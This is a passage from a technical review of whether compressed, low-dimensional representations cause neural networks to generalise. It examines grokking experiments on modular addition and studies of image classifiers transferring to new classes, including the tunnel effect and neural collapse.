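Rajpal and Goodman compared the turning point of Ψ to grokking, in which a network memorises its training data first and generalises later. Because of this delay, researchers can check whether the network's activity loses dimensions before the network generalises, and whether forcing that loss makes the network generalise sooner.

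In *How to Tame Grokking*, Kazanskii (2026) penalised networks for using many directions, and they generalised up to 52 times sooner. This is some of the most direct evidence that compression can cause generalisation, because it comes from an intervention. But the detailed results fit poorly with the idea that fewer dimensions are better, and the penalty may work in some other way.

### Filling in an addition table

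In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) described the effect in small transformers that learned tables of operations such as addition modulo 97, the task Clauw and colleagues used. In this task, numbers wrap around like hours on a clock, so 60 + 50 is 13. The full table has 97 × 97 = 9,409 entries. The network receives each number as an arbitrary symbol, with no information about its size or neighbours. The experimenters train it on a random selection of entries and test it on the rest.

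A network that only memorises entries scores perfectly in training and about 1 per cent on the test. In the most extreme example, division modulo 97, training accuracy was close to perfect within 1,000 steps, but test accuracy took nearly a million steps to reach that level. The delay is longer when the network has less data. It also depends on weight decay, a standard technique that pulls every weight towards zero during training. With weight decay, networks needed less than half as much data to generalise as they did with most of the other changes that Power and colleagues tried.

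### Structure in the embeddings

Liu, Kitouni and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Grokking*, traced generalisation to the arrangement of the embeddings, the adjustable vectors that stand for the symbols inside the network. In their simplest model, which learns ordinary addition, the network sums the embeddings of two numbers and a decoder turns the total into an answer. Suppose 6 + 8 is in the training set and 5 + 9 is not. If

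$$E_5 + E_9 = E_6 + E_8$$

the decoder receives the same input for both pairs, so having learned to answer 14 to one, it answers 14 to the other. The four embeddings form a parallelogram. Accuracy calculated from the arrangement of the embeddings closely matched the networks' actual accuracy.

Numbers spaced evenly and in order along a line satisfy every equation of this kind, while numbers scattered at random along a line satisfy almost none, even though both are one-dimensional. In this account, the arrangement produces generalisation, and a low dimension does not help without it.

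A circle is a suitable arrangement of embeddings for modular addition. Liu and colleagues trained a transformer on addition modulo 53 and saw a circle emerge in the first two principal components of its embeddings as test accuracy became perfect. The effective dimension of the embeddings rose until the network generalised, then fell sharply. This timing fits the idea that generalisation arrives with a low-dimensional structure, but it is not evidence that the embeddings had to compress first.

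Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how a transformer uses such circles to add numbers. The transformer turns each number into an angle and adds two numbers by adding their angles. They divided training into memorisation, the gradual formation of this method, and a cleanup in which the network removes its memorised answers. If they are right, some of the compression may be cleanup that happens after the network has learned a general method.

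### A penalty on the extra directions

Kazanskii's main network has four hidden layers of 128 units each. It trains on 30 per cent of the table for addition modulo 97 and is tested on the other 70 per cent. In each hidden layer, the method ranks the covariance eigenvalues $\mu_j$ from largest to smallest and adds to the training objective

$$\lambda \sum_{j=d^*+1}^{128} \mu_j$$

The penalty applies only to variance outside the leading $d^*$ directions. If a layer's eigenvalues were 4, 4, 1 and 1 and the target $d^*$ were 2, the penalty would be 2λ. The penalty starts at step 2,000, after the network has had time to fit its training data, and rises to full strength over 333 steps.

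Without the penalty, networks took 362,000 steps on average to generalise. One of the five runs never generalised, and the average counts it as 500,000 steps, the training limit. With the best settings, the average was 6,900 steps and every run succeeded. The average fell from 331,000 to 8,400 steps for modular division and from 300,000 to 12,800 for composing permutations. Small transformers also generalised sooner, but only by a factor of 1.5 to 2.

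Kazanskii chose the best settings by their test results, which makes these numbers look slightly better than they should, but the choice of baseline matters more. The baseline networks had a weight decay of 0.1, whereas Power and colleagues used 1 in most of their experiments. When Kazanskii raised it to 1 and left out the penalty, all five networks generalised, after 27,200 steps on average with a standard deviation of 43,900. The wide spread suggests one very slow run, since four runs near 7,000 steps and one near 108,000 would give roughly these figures. Ordinary weight decay can therefore produce most of the speed-up on addition without any explicit pressure on dimension. This makes the factor of 52 less remarkable, but it isn't evidence against compression as the cause, because weight decay may itself compress the representations.

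### More compression was not better

If generalisation came from having fewer dimensions, lower targets should have worked better, at least until the network had too few dimensions for the task. Kazanskii tried seven targets, with ten runs each:

| Target dimension $d^*$ | Addition: thousands of steps | Division: thousands of steps | Division: successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 362.1 ± 111.0 | 330.9 ± 100.9 | 5 of 5 |
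| 2 | 17.0 ± 16.3 | 81.1 ± 154.3 | 9 of 10 |
| 4 | 17.6 ± 20.5 | 62.3 ± 154.0 | 9 of 10 |
| 8 | 15.2 ± 24.3 | 64.8 ± 110.8 | 10 of 10 |
| 16 | 7.0 ± 1.5 | 37.1 ± 41.0 | 10 of 10 |
| 32 | 8.0 ± 2.7 | 19.5 ± 15.5 | 10 of 10 |
| 48 | 14.5 ± 18.1 | 61.9 ± 154.1 | 9 of 10 |
| 64 | 7.0 ± 1.3 | 60.9 ± 154.5 | 9 of 10 |

On addition, targets of 8 or fewer gave slower and more erratic results than most of the larger ones, though every penalised run generalised. Targets of 16 and 64 tied for the best average. A target of 64 compresses very mildly, since it leaves half of the layer's directions unpenalised, but it worked as well as any stricter target.

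The differences between targets are less reliable than they look. Nine runs near 7,000 steps and one near 86,000 would roughly reproduce the result for a target of 8. In a separate set of five runs, a target of 8 averaged 6,700 steps and a target of 16 averaged 6,900. On division, the average for a target of 64 includes one failed run counted as 500,000 steps, while the nine successful runs averaged about 12,000. The data do show that a wide range of targets worked about equally well and that the strictest ones had no advantage.

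The mathematics of the task suggests why very few dimensions might be awkward. Suppose a network places the sum of a and b on a single circle and gives each possible answer c the score

$$\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi(a+b-c)}{97}\right)$$

The correct answer scores 1, but its neighbours score 0.9979, a lead of only 0.0021. Now add a second circle, on which each number sits ten times as far round, and sum the two scores. The lead over the closest rival rises to about 0.20, nearly a hundred times as much. One circle takes two dimensions and two circles take four, so extra dimensions can make the right answer much easier to pick out. (This is a deduction from the task. Kazanskii did not examine which circles the networks used.)

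The effect also depended on when the penalty started. On addition, runs averaged 21,900 steps when it started at step 500 and 7,000 when it started at step 2,000. Kazanskii suggests that early compression disrupts useful representations before they have formed. But on division, starting at step 500 or 1,000 gave the best averages, with no failures, so the harm from early compression may be specific to addition or to the settings used there.

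The clearest evidence that compression can hurt comes from wider transformers. A penalty with a target of 4 dimensions roughly halved the time to generalise in a transformer of width 32. At width 64, all five networks without the penalty generalised, but only two of the five with it did, and at width 128 only one with it did. Kazanskii kept the target and the penalty's strength fixed as the width grew, and retuning them might restore the benefit. Even so, these failures are evidence against a general rule that compression helps.

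### Did compression come first?

Kazanskii dates the collapse of dimension to the first step at which the participation ratio of the deepest hidden layer falls below half its starting value. In networks without the penalty, this happened after roughly 15,000 to 25,000 steps, but generalisation came only after 250,000 to 500,000. In one set of runs, the average gap for the four networks that generalised was 264,000 steps. Halving the dimension was therefore clearly not enough to make these networks generalise.

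With the penalty, dimension collapsed after just under 4,000 steps, and generalisation followed 2,000 to 3,000 steps later. This order is weaker evidence that compression causes generalisation than it seems, because the penalty acts directly on dimension and starts early, so it would produce an early collapse whether or not generalisation depended on one.

In other measurements, generalisation came before compression. Truong (2026), in *At-Grok Is Not Converged*, tracked the effective rank of the embedding matrix in networks learning addition modulo 59. In the networks that generalised fastest, the rank fell from about 50 when test accuracy reached 90 per cent to about 7 at the end of training. After a network had generalised, its embeddings typically took another 18,000 steps to settle, about as long as the network had taken to generalise.

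Much of the disagreement comes from definitions. Kazanskii measures when the dimension of a deep layer's activity first halves, while Truong measures when the rank of the embedding weights has nearly stopped falling. A dimension that dropped from 60 to 25 before generalisation and from 25 to 7 afterwards would count as compressing before generalisation by Kazanskii's definition and after it by Truong's. The timing also depends on the architecture. Adding LayerNorm, which rescales each layer's activity, to one transformer reduced the share of compression that came before generalisation from 87 to 25 per cent.

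Estimates of intrinsic dimension tend to fall at about the same time as test accuracy rises. *Topological Signatures of Grokking* (2026) puts the local dimension at 20 to 25 during memorisation and about 5 after the switch, and *Less is More* (2025) also reports a drop that coincides with grokking. In *Relating Regularization and Generalization through the Intrinsic Dimension of Activations* (2022), the dimension sometimes spiked just as generalisation began and then fell below its earlier level. (The "dimension" in two papers on grokking from April 2026, Wang's *Grokking as Dimensional Phase Transition in Neural Networks* and *Dimensional Criticality at Grokking Across MLPs and Transformers*, describes how cascades of gradient updates grow with the number of parameters, and has nothing to do with the dimension of representations.)

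Truong's experiments also include something close to a counterexample to the claim that networks must compress to generalise. They manipulated the weight norm, the overall size of a network's weights, which is a rival explanation for the delay that goes back to Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*. After every training step, Truong rescaled the weights to a fixed norm, a technique that *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) also uses. At the smallest norm on the addition task, test accuracy levelled off near 99 per cent, yet the embeddings never compressed: their effective rank was still about 42 after 200,000 steps. Truong sets this case aside because accuracy never reached 100 per cent. But 99 per cent is far beyond what memorisation can achieve, so most of the generalisation came without compression of the embeddings. (Deeper layers may have compressed.)

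Across the other norms on this task, a larger norm went with later generalisation (rank correlation 0.85) but was only weakly related to when the embeddings finished compressing (0.29). If finishing this compression triggered generalisation, the two times should have varied together.

### Holding compression back

The reverse experiment is to stop a network from compressing its representations and see whether it still generalises. In *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026) tried to do this in a transformer by mixing 10 per cent of another example's representation into each example's own during training. The average time to generalise rose from about 14,400 to 19,400 steps. When they also rescaled the weights to follow the norm of an ordinary network, the average rose to about 22,700 steps, so a change in weight norm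 does not explain the delay.

Blending is an odd way to control dimension, though. If the two examples are unrelated, the covariance of the blended representations is

$$(0.9^2 + 0.1^2)\,C = 0.82\,C$$

where C is the original covariance. Every eigenvalue shrinks by the same factor, so the blending itself leaves the effective dimension unchanged. Any effect on dimension has to come from the way the network adapts. Meanwhile, each example arrives at the output contaminated with evidence for a different answer, which could slow learning by itself. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that they did not rule out side effects on training. They also describe the blending as keeping the spread of variance above the level at which networks normally generalise, yet all ten networks in the first version of the experiment generalised anyway. If that description is accurate, reaching that level is not necessary.

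The same paper reports a network that compressed without generalising. It measures compression by spectral entropy, which is 1 when variance is spread equally over all directions and 0 when it lies along one. The transformers generalised at about 0.61. A multilayer perceptron, a simpler network without attention, fell from 0.76 to 0.15 on addition modulo 41 and still scored close to zero on new pairs after 80,000 steps. Its activity had collapsed onto a few directions that had almost no correlation with the circular structure of the task. It might have generalised eventually, since Kazanskii's perceptrons often needed more than 250,000 steps, but it stayed highly compressed for tens of thousands of steps without doing so.

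### Fewer directions or less activity?

A network can reduce Kazanskii's penalty without losing any dimensions. The penalty equals the total variance minus the variance in the leading directions, so it falls when all of a layer's activity shrinks, as well as when the variance becomes concentrated in those directions. For example, halving all of a layer's activity turns eigenvalues of 4, 4, 1 and 1 into 1, 1, 0.25 and 0.25. With a target of two dimensions, the penalty falls from 2λ to 0.5λ, while the participation ratio stays at 2.9.

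Kazanskii's perceptrons apply LayerNorm after each hidden layer, which limits the shrinking but does not prevent it. Leaving aside any learned rescaling, LayerNorm gives every representation in a 128-unit layer a squared length of 128. The network can still make its representations more alike by adding the same vector to all of them. If this shared part makes up 96 of the 128, the variance is only 32, though the representations may still vary along as many directions as before. In the transformers, the penalty applies to activity before the next normalisation, so the network could shrink that activity with little effect on its answers.

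Uniform shrinking cannot have been the penalty's only effect, because it would not have changed the participation ratio, which dropped sharply when the penalty began. The ratio then partly recovered, reaching higher levels for larger targets, but test accuracy followed a broadly similar course at the four targets plotted, from 8 to 64. The dimension at which a network settled therefore seems to have made little difference to when it generalised.

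Kazanskii compares the penalty with weight decay and with GrokFast, a method that amplifies slow-changing gradients, but reports no control that holds total variance or the size of the activity fixed. Two extra experiments would help. One would penalise total variance, with no free directions. The other would divide the existing penalty by total variance, so that shrinking all activity uniformly would not reduce it. If the first worked as well as the original penalty and the second did not, the benefit would come from the size of the activity. The run with a target of 2 is close to a penalty on total variance, and it generalised about 20 times sooner than the baseline.

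Independent evidence suggests that the size of activity matters. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) describes transformers whose internal activity has a fixed length, so that only its direction can vary. They learned modular addition without a separate memorisation phase, although the constraint removes only length and does not otherwise limit the number of dimensions. The cause is still uncertain because the fast versions of this design also change other things. *Dissecting Geometric Constraints in Grokking* (2026), a 960-run study of the design, lists a normalised readout, a larger output scale, a special initialisation and no weight decay.

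Kazanskii hypothesises that the penalty raises the loss for diffuse, memorising solutions and so pushes training towards compact ones, but does not claim that dimension is the only cause. The hypothesis is reasonable, and it is consistent with the similar results for targets from 16 to 64 if the benefit comes from removing many weak directions. But that is a much looser claim than one about low dimension, and pressure on the size of the activity could explain the same results.

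### New pairs of familiar numbers

The test pairs for all of these networks were drawn at random from the same table as the training pairs. With 30 per cent of the table used for training, each number appears about 29 times in first position and 29 times in second, so every symbol in the test also appears many times in training. Filling in the rest of the table is therefore ordinary generalisation, even though it happens late in training. The results bear on OOD generalisation only indirectly, by showing that pressure on representations can change which solution a network learns.

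A fully trained network also cannot handle a 98th symbol. The new symbol's embedding would still be random, with no place on the circle, and the other 97 symbols would need rearranging because adding a symbol changes the table.

A modest step towards OOD data would be to withhold all 400 pairs formed from 20 of the numbers. The network could still learn each number's position on the circle from its pairs with the other 77, so a complete circular solution should give the right answers for the withheld pairs, while a patchwork of local rules might not. Kazanskii used only random splits, so it is unknown whether the penalty would help with the withheld pairs or only speed up learning on the rest of the table.

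## Why do more compressed image models often transfer worse to new classes?

Researchers can test image classifiers on classes that never appeared in training, which is a stricter test than the addition table allows. In most of these experiments, linear probes separate the new classes less well when the representations are more compressed.

These results are the main evidence against the view that compression explains how networks cope with unfamiliar data. Some come from interventions, which makes them harder to dismiss. But they vary widely with the training data, and a few recent results suggest the opposite.

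### The tunnel effect

In *The Tunnel Effect*, Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023) attached a linear probe to every layer of several image classifiers and found that most layers seemed to contribute little. In VGG-19, a 19-layer convolutional network trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a probe on layer 7 reached 98 per cent of the network's final accuracy. They call the layers up to this point the extractor and the remaining layers the tunnel.

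Inside the tunnel, the object manifolds (the clouds of points belonging to each class) shrink and move apart. The numerical rank, which counts the singular values above a thousandth of the largest, falls to about the number of classes. It stops there because, if each of ten classes shrinks to a single point, the ten points span at most nine dimensions, just as two points span a line and three span a plane. This shrinking is neural collapse, which researchers first described in the last hidden layer. In its complete form, the class points are also equally far from one another.

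Masarczyk and colleagues then trained new probes on ten classes from CIFAR-100. In most cases, accuracy was highest at the last layer before the tunnel and then dropped along with the numerical rank. The tunnel layers, which added almost nothing for the old classes, made the representations less useful for new ones.

More compressed models often transfer worse, probably because the training task does not require a network to preserve differences within a class. CIFAR-10 has a single class for trucks, but the features that distinguish one truck from another may be needed to tell apart the buses, tractors and tanks in CIFAR-100.

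Information can still be present when the numerical rank is low, however. Suppose a network shrinks the direction that separates buses from tractors until its standard deviation is a fortieth of the largest one. Its variance is then 1/1,600 of the largest, so it no longer counts towards the numerical rank, but a linear probe could still use it by giving it a weight 40 times as large. Whether the probe learns this weight depends on how long it trains, how many labels it has and how strongly its training penalises large weights. A drop in probe accuracy can therefore mean either that the network has deleted a distinction or only that it has made the distinction harder to find. Rescaling every direction to the same variance before training the probe would help to show which has happened.

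The collapse also comes early in training. In VGG-19, the rank of the deeper layers fell to near the number of classes within the first 75 steps. In grokking, by contrast, much of the compression can come long after the network has fitted its training data.

### What makes the tunnel longer or shorter

The number of training classes matters. When Masarczyk and colleagues trained on fewer of the CIFAR-100 classes, the tunnel started earlier and probes on CIFAR-10 did worse. But all of their images were only 32 pixels wide. Harun, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?*, tested whether the effect extends beyond such small datasets. They trained 64 networks, mostly on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, and fitted 8,604 linear probes to their layers. For each network and each unfamiliar dataset, they calculated the share of new-class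 accuracy that survives to the last hidden layer:

$$r = 100 \times \frac{\text{probe accuracy at the last hidden layer}}{\text{probe accuracy at the best layer}}$$

Averaged over eight unfamiliar datasets, 39 of the 64 networks retained less than 80 per cent, and only four retained 95 per cent or more. The design allowed matched comparisons:

| Change | Average retained before | Average retained after |
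|---|---|---|
| Adding random crops and flips of the training images | 64.3% | 78.4% |
| Removing early layers' pooling, which halves image resolution | 64.9% | 84.4% |
| Deepening a VGG network from 11 to 17 layers | 89.2% | 69.4% |
| Replacing an 11-layer VGG with ResNet-34 | 87.2% | 62.8% |

Harun and colleagues use the last comparison to study the effect of the number of parameters per training image, which more than doubles. But ResNet-34 is also three times as deep and has a different design, so the comparison can't isolate that effect.

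They also varied the number of classes and the amount of data separately. With the training set fixed at 10,000 images, going from 10 classes to 100 greatly weakened the tunnel, since more classes force a network to preserve more distinctions. With the number of classes fixed at 100, going from 100 images per class to 700 made little difference, since the extra images didn't require the network to preserve any more distinctions.

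Among eight widely used networks trained on the full 1,000 classes of ImageNet, most had no tunnel, and the two ResNet-50 models had a weak one. Harun and colleagues therefore revised the hypothesis. They proposed that the extractor grows longer as the training data become more diverse, and that with enough diversity it takes up the whole network.

In one of their examples, the boundary between extractor and tunnel is also unclear. In a 17-layer VGG trained on small images, accuracy on new classes began to fall at layer 9, but accuracy on the training classes did not reach 95 per cent of its final value until layer 14. Layers 9 to 14 were therefore still improving accuracy on the training classes while making the representations worse for new ones, which looks more like a trade-off than redundancy.

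The retained share can mislead when read alone because it is a relative measure. A network whose probe accuracy peaks at 40 per cent and stays there retains 100 per cent, while one that peaks at 60 per cent and ends at 50 retains only 83 per cent, even though it is more accurate at both its peak and its final layer. Raising image resolution from 32 to 224 pixels had a small effect on the retained share but a large effect on a measure that combines absolute accuracy on old and new classes.

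These comparisons varied the data and the architecture, and compression changed along with them. To test whether compression itself worsens transfer, experimenters have to manipulate it more directly.

### Loosening the collapse

That is roughly what Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025), in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, did. They measured collapse as

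$$\mathrm{NC1} = \frac{1}{C}\,\mathrm{tr}\!\left(\Sigma_W\,\Sigma_B^{\dagger}\right)$$

where C is the number of classes, $\Sigma_W$ is the covariance within classes, $\Sigma_B$ is the covariance between class means and † marks a pseudo-inverse, which plays the role of division. A small value means that each class is tight compared with the gaps between classes, so a lower NC1 means stronger collapse.

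To weaken the collapse, they added a term to the training objective:

$$-\frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log\,\min_{i\neq n}\lVert \bar z_n-\bar z_i\rVert$$

Here $\bar z_n$ is the representation of image n, rescaled to length one, and N is the number of images in the batch. The term is large when an image's nearest neighbour is very close, so training pushes neighbours apart, including neighbours of the same class. Harun and colleagues trained VGG17 networks on ten ImageNet classes with different values of α and tested them with probes on eight other datasets:

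| Strength α | Effective rank | Error on training classes | Average error on unfamiliar datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,212 | 9.2% | 77.8% |
| 0.1 | 2,964 | 9.8% | 68.9% |
| 0.2 | 3,171 | 10.2% | 67.9% |
| 0.6 | 3,761 | 12.0% | 65.2% |
| 1.0 | 4,815 | 12.8% | 65.0% |

With the data and architecture unchanged, the average error on unfamiliar datasets fell by 12.8 percentage points, while the error on the training classes rose by 3.6. This is good causal evidence that something about the spread of representations affects transfer. If forcing activity into fewer directions generally helped with unfamiliar data, we would expect the opposite result.

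It is less clear whether the number of dimensions was responsible. The term acts on the distance between neighbours, so it may help mainly by keeping differences within a class large enough for a probe to detect. The weakest setting produced about 70 per cent of the improvement, and the last increase in strength raised the rank by more than a quarter but cut the error by only 0.2 points. The ranks are also hard to interpret. Elsewhere in the paper, an unpenalised VGG17 trained on ten classes ends with an effective rank of about ten, not 2,212, perhaps because Harun and colleagues pooled the activity differently.

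The benefit was also much smaller with more classes. In networks trained on 100 ImageNet classes, an α of 0.05 reduced the error from 44.6 to 41.9 per cent. Doubling α weakened the collapse further, but the error rose to 42.6 per cent.

For the main experiments, Harun and colleagues combined this term with a projector, two extra layers with frozen weights that encourage collapse. This let them compare a loosely packed layer with a tightly packed one in the same network. In VGG17, the encoder before the projector had an NC1 of 2.18 and an error of 41.9 per cent on unfamiliar datasets, while the projector had an NC1 of 0.39 and an error of 66.4 per cent. The encoder also had a lower error than the projector in ResNet18 (47.7 against 63.1 per cent) and in a small vision transformer (52.6 against 63.5 per cent).

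The projector was, however, better than the encoder at detecting unfamiliar images. With the threshold set to accept 95 per cent of familiar images, the projector misclassified 65 per cent of unfamiliar images as familiar, compared with 88 per cent for the encoder. Tight clusters leave empty space between them, where unfamiliar inputs can be easier to detect. The collapse that makes it harder to learn from unfamiliar inputs may therefore help a system that has to reject them.

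The full method cut average transfer error by 7.7 points in VGG17 and 1.7 points in ResNet18, compared with ordinary networks of the same type. It made almost no difference in the transformer.

Other comparisons in the paper suggest that collapse only partly explains transfer, because networks that are about equally collapsed can have quite different transfer errors. Training VGG17 with squared error instead of cross-entropy barely changed the encoder's NC1 (2.27 against 2.18) but raised its transfer error from 41.9 to 59.6 per cent. A version with batch normalisation had an NC1 of 1.40 and an error of 52.0 per cent, while a version with group normalisation and no spreading term was slightly more collapsed, at 1.31, but had an error of only 44.6 per cent.

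### Equally accurate networks that transfer differently

Comparing layers within one network doesn't show whether compression can reveal which of several trained networks will transfer best. Chou and colleagues trained networks from several families, including ResNet, VGG, MobileNet, EfficientNet and DenseNet, on CIFAR-10. For each architecture and each of two optimisers, they tried four learning rates, four strengths of weight decay and three random seeds. All the networks scored above 99 per cent on the training images and between 88 and 95 per cent on test images. Chou and colleagues then trained probes on CIFAR-100 and, in some experiments, on a shrunken version of ImageNet.

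They wanted a measurement that needs only the familiar data, so they examined the object manifolds of the CIFAR-10 classes, which are the clouds of points that each class's images form in the last hidden layer. Two of their markers come from a theory of how easily a linear classifier can separate these clouds. Effective dimension counts the directions in which a class varies, giving more weight to the points that matter for separating it from other classes. Effective utility runs from 0 to 1 and is low when a network has compressed its classes more than separating them requires.

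Networks with lower effective dimension and lower utility did worse on new classes across architectures, model sizes, optimisers and both unfamiliar datasets. The ordinary participation ratio of each class also strongly predicted performance on new classes, so the result does not depend on the more elaborate theory. Numerical rank was predictive in most settings but failed in a few, such as VGG-19 trained with stochastic gradient descent, and NC1 was less consistent. Accuracy on familiar images predicted performance on new classes only weakly.

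Chou and colleagues interpret low values as overspecialisation, meaning that the network relies on a few features that suit the training classes, much as it does when it learns a shortcut. This interpretation fits the results, but they did not identify which features the compressed networks had lost.

### Choosing between two sets of ImageNet weights

They then tried the markers on networks that other people had trained. The software library PyTorch offers 20 image architectures with two sets of trained weights each, labelled v1 and v2. The v2 weights are always more accurate on ImageNet, usually because of a better training recipe, so people would normally choose them for a new task.

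Chou and colleagues predicted which of two sets of weights would transfer better only when one had clearly higher effective dimension and utility, allowing for the uncertainty in both estimates. They made predictions for 14 pairs and tested each by training linear probes for nine other datasets, giving 126 comparisons. The predictions were correct in 92 of these, or 73 per cent. Choosing by ImageNet accuracy was correct in only 37 per cent.

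The markers clearly succeed for RegNet X 1.6GF, a convolutional network. Its v1 weights have a higher effective dimension than its v2 weights (11.35 against 9.19) and a higher utility (0.935 against 0.908), so the markers predict that v1 will transfer better.

| Test | Accuracy with v1 | Accuracy with v2 |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (training classes) | 77.0% | 79.7% |
| Pets | 91.9% | 92.4% |
| Flowers | 88.3% | 79.2% |
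| Food | 72.4% | 68.0% |
| Plant and animal species | 39.3% | 32.7% |
| Places | 44.3% | 43.5% |
| Cars | 54.0% | 40.5% |
| Textures | 68.6% | 67.1% |
| Aircraft | 40.4% | 23.0% |
| Skin lesions | 79.5% | 78.3% |

The v1 weights do better on eight of the nine new datasets, by 6 points on average and by 17 on aircraft. The exception is pets. ImageNet already includes more than a hundred dog breeds, so a network that has specialised in ImageNet's classes has also specialised in much of the pets test. The v2 weights did better on pets in ten of the 13 pairs in which the markers favoured v1.

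The comparison of 73 with 37 per cent makes the markers look better than they are. Choosing by ImageNet accuracy was right in 67 of 180 comparisons (37 per cent), but these cover all 20 pairs, including six for which the markers gave no prediction. More importantly, v2 always has the higher ImageNet accuracy, so choosing by accuracy means always choosing v2. Always choosing v1 instead uses no geometry and, based on the published accuracies, would have been right in 85 of the 126 comparisons for which the markers gave a prediction (67 per cent). The markers did better than that rule only because they correctly chose v2 for one network, WideResNet-50.

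The nine results for each pair are also not independent, and many of the v2 weights probably share parts of the same newer training recipe. Chou and colleagues mention that one part is label smoothing, which trains a network towards slightly softened labels. Harun and colleagues (2025) note that label smoothing intensifies neural collapse. The recipe could therefore have made the networks both more compressed and less transferable, through mechanisms that differ between networks.

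Two of the three vision transformers mostly did not follow the pattern. For ViT-H/14, the markers predicted that v1 would transfer better, but this was true on only one of nine datasets. For ViT-L/16, the markers were right on four. ViT-L/16 had the largest fall in effective dimension of any pair, from 9.56 to 6.49, yet its accuracy rose from 58 to 66 per cent on plant and animal species and from 45 to 56 per cent on aircraft. ViT-B/16 followed the pattern on seven datasets. Without the three transformers, the markers' success rate would have been 81 per cent.

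The transformers' v1 weights also come from fitting only a linear classifier to ImageNet, on top of features learned from a much larger collection, while the v2 weights come from fine-tuning the whole network. Fine-tuning on ImageNet evidently both compressed the two larger models' representations and improved their transfer in most cases.

Other markers, including the participation ratio and NC1, were right in 62 to 76 per cent of comparisons when used alone or in pairs. Class geometry therefore contains some information about transfer, but no single measure is clearly better than the others.

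### Where the pattern stops

The finding about new classes does not extend to altered images of old ones. When Chou and colleagues tested the CIFAR-10 networks on noisy, foggy or pixelated versions of the same ten classes, accuracy on clean test images best predicted accuracy on the altered ones, though not always reliably. We would expect this if the harm comes from losing distinctions within classes.

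High dimension does not guarantee good transfer either. Untrained networks have object manifolds of very high dimension, but they generalise badly because the variation within those manifolds has little to do with image content. The relationship that Chou and colleagues found holds among networks that have learned the training task about equally well. The best dimension for transfer must lie somewhere between that of an untrained network and that of a completely collapsed one.

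All of these tests train probes with new labels, so they are only indirect evidence about Rajpal and Goodman's networks, which apparently had to handle new systems without such help. Better starting features also help less when the whole network is fine-tuned. When Chou and colleagues did this on flowers and cars, networks starting from the v1 and v2 weights ended with similar accuracy, although those starting from v1 sometimes learned faster at first.

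Finally, Chou and colleagues' evidence is correlational. Learning rate and weight decay affect many properties of a network besides the dimension of its object manifolds. The spreading term in the 2025 experiments gives their results some causal support, but those experiments used other networks, and the term changed distances between points as well as rank.

### Collapse that carries over to new classes

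There is a serious reply to all this. Galanti, György and Hutter (2021), in *On the Role of Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning*, argue that collapse can explain why transfer works. They measure how collapsed two classes are by

$$V = \frac{\mathrm{Var}_1 + \mathrm{Var}_2}{2\,\lVert \mu_1 - \mu_2 \rVert^2}$$

where Var is the variance of a class's representations around their mean μ. If two new classes form tight, distant clusters, a few labelled examples are enough to locate each cluster, and the classifier can assign every other image to the nearest one.

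The argument treats whole classes as data points. Just as a network trained on many images of trucks can recognise new images of trucks, a network that learns to form tight clusters for many classes can do so for new classes, provided that the old and new classes are random draws from the same pool. The gap in collapse between old and new classes shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of training classes. Going from 5 classes to 60 would make it about 3.5 times smaller, other things being equal.

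Galanti and colleagues also prove that, with k new classes and n labelled examples of each, the average error of a nearest-mean classifier is at most

$$16\,(k-1)\,V\left(1+\frac{1}{n}\right)$$

This guarantee is loose. With five classes and five examples of each, V = 0.01 gives an error bound of 77 per cent, which is hardly better than the 80 per cent error of random guessing. The bounds are much stronger under extra assumptions about the shape of the clusters.

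The experiments are more persuasive than the bound. Galanti and colleagues trained networks on between 5 and 60 classes and tested them on new five-way classification problems with a few labelled images. As training went on, the new classes became more tightly clustered too. But when the networks were trained on more classes, the training classes became less tightly clustered, while the new classes became more tightly clustered and accuracy on them improved.

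This removes most of the apparent conflict with Chou and colleagues, who measured the geometry of the training classes. In both studies, networks with less tightly packed training classes transferred better. Transfer improves when the *new* classes form tight clusters, and a network that strongly compresses a few training classes may lose the features needed to separate new ones into such clusters. The results are also consistent with the 2024 finding that the number of classes is one of the strongest influences on the tunnel.

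New classes may not have to collapse in every direction either. *Directional Neural Collapse Explains Few-Shot Transfer in Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) studies networks trained without labels and requires collapse only along the directions that separate the classes. Suppose the means of two classes are 2 units apart along one axis, and each class has a variance of 0.04 along that axis and a variance of 1 along each of 50 others. Galanti and colleagues' V is about 12.5 across all directions, which suggests poor separation, but only 0.01 along the axis that separates the classes. A linear classifier with enough labels can use that axis and ignore the rest. The other 50 directions remain available for distinguishing other classes.

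*Neural Collapse by Design* (Koromilas, Gianakopoulos and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct recent challenge to the link between compression and poor transfer. It introduces two training objectives that bring a network much closer to complete neural collapse by using only the direction of each representation, not its length. Across four benchmarks, including the 1,000-class ImageNet, the resulting networks scored at least 95 per cent on measures of collapse and were more accurate on the training classes than networks trained with ordinary cross-entropy. They were also more robust to corrupted images and transferred better, with an average relative improvement of 5.5 per cent (equivalent to raising an accuracy of 60 per cent to about 63).

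This result is evidence that collapse does not always damage transfer. The new objectives change more than the degree of collapse, so the improvement may have another cause, but that cause must have outweighed any harm from collapse. The number of classes probably matters too. A fully collapsed network trained on 10 classes has 9 dimensions in which to place new images, while one trained on 1,000 classes has up to 999. Training networks with these objectives on 10, 100 and 1,000 classes would help test whether the benefit disappears when there are few classes.

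### High-dimensional models of the visual cortex

The case for low-dimensional representations began with the brain, but evidence from artificial networks that resemble the visual cortex favours high dimensionality. In *High-performing neural network models of visual cortex benefit from high latent dimensionality*, Elmoznino and Bonner (2024) examined 568 layers from convolutional networks, most of them ResNets, trained on a variety of tasks. They estimated each layer's effective dimensionality from its responses to 10,000 photographs. They then used a linear model to predict recorded brain activity from the layer's activity, and tested the predictions on images not used to fit the model.

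Layers with higher dimensionality better predicted activity in a monkey's high-level visual cortex, and the same was true for human brain scans. Differences in depth and number of parameters did not explain this relationship. Higher-dimensional layers were also better for learning new categories of images, which agrees with the work on the tunnel effect.

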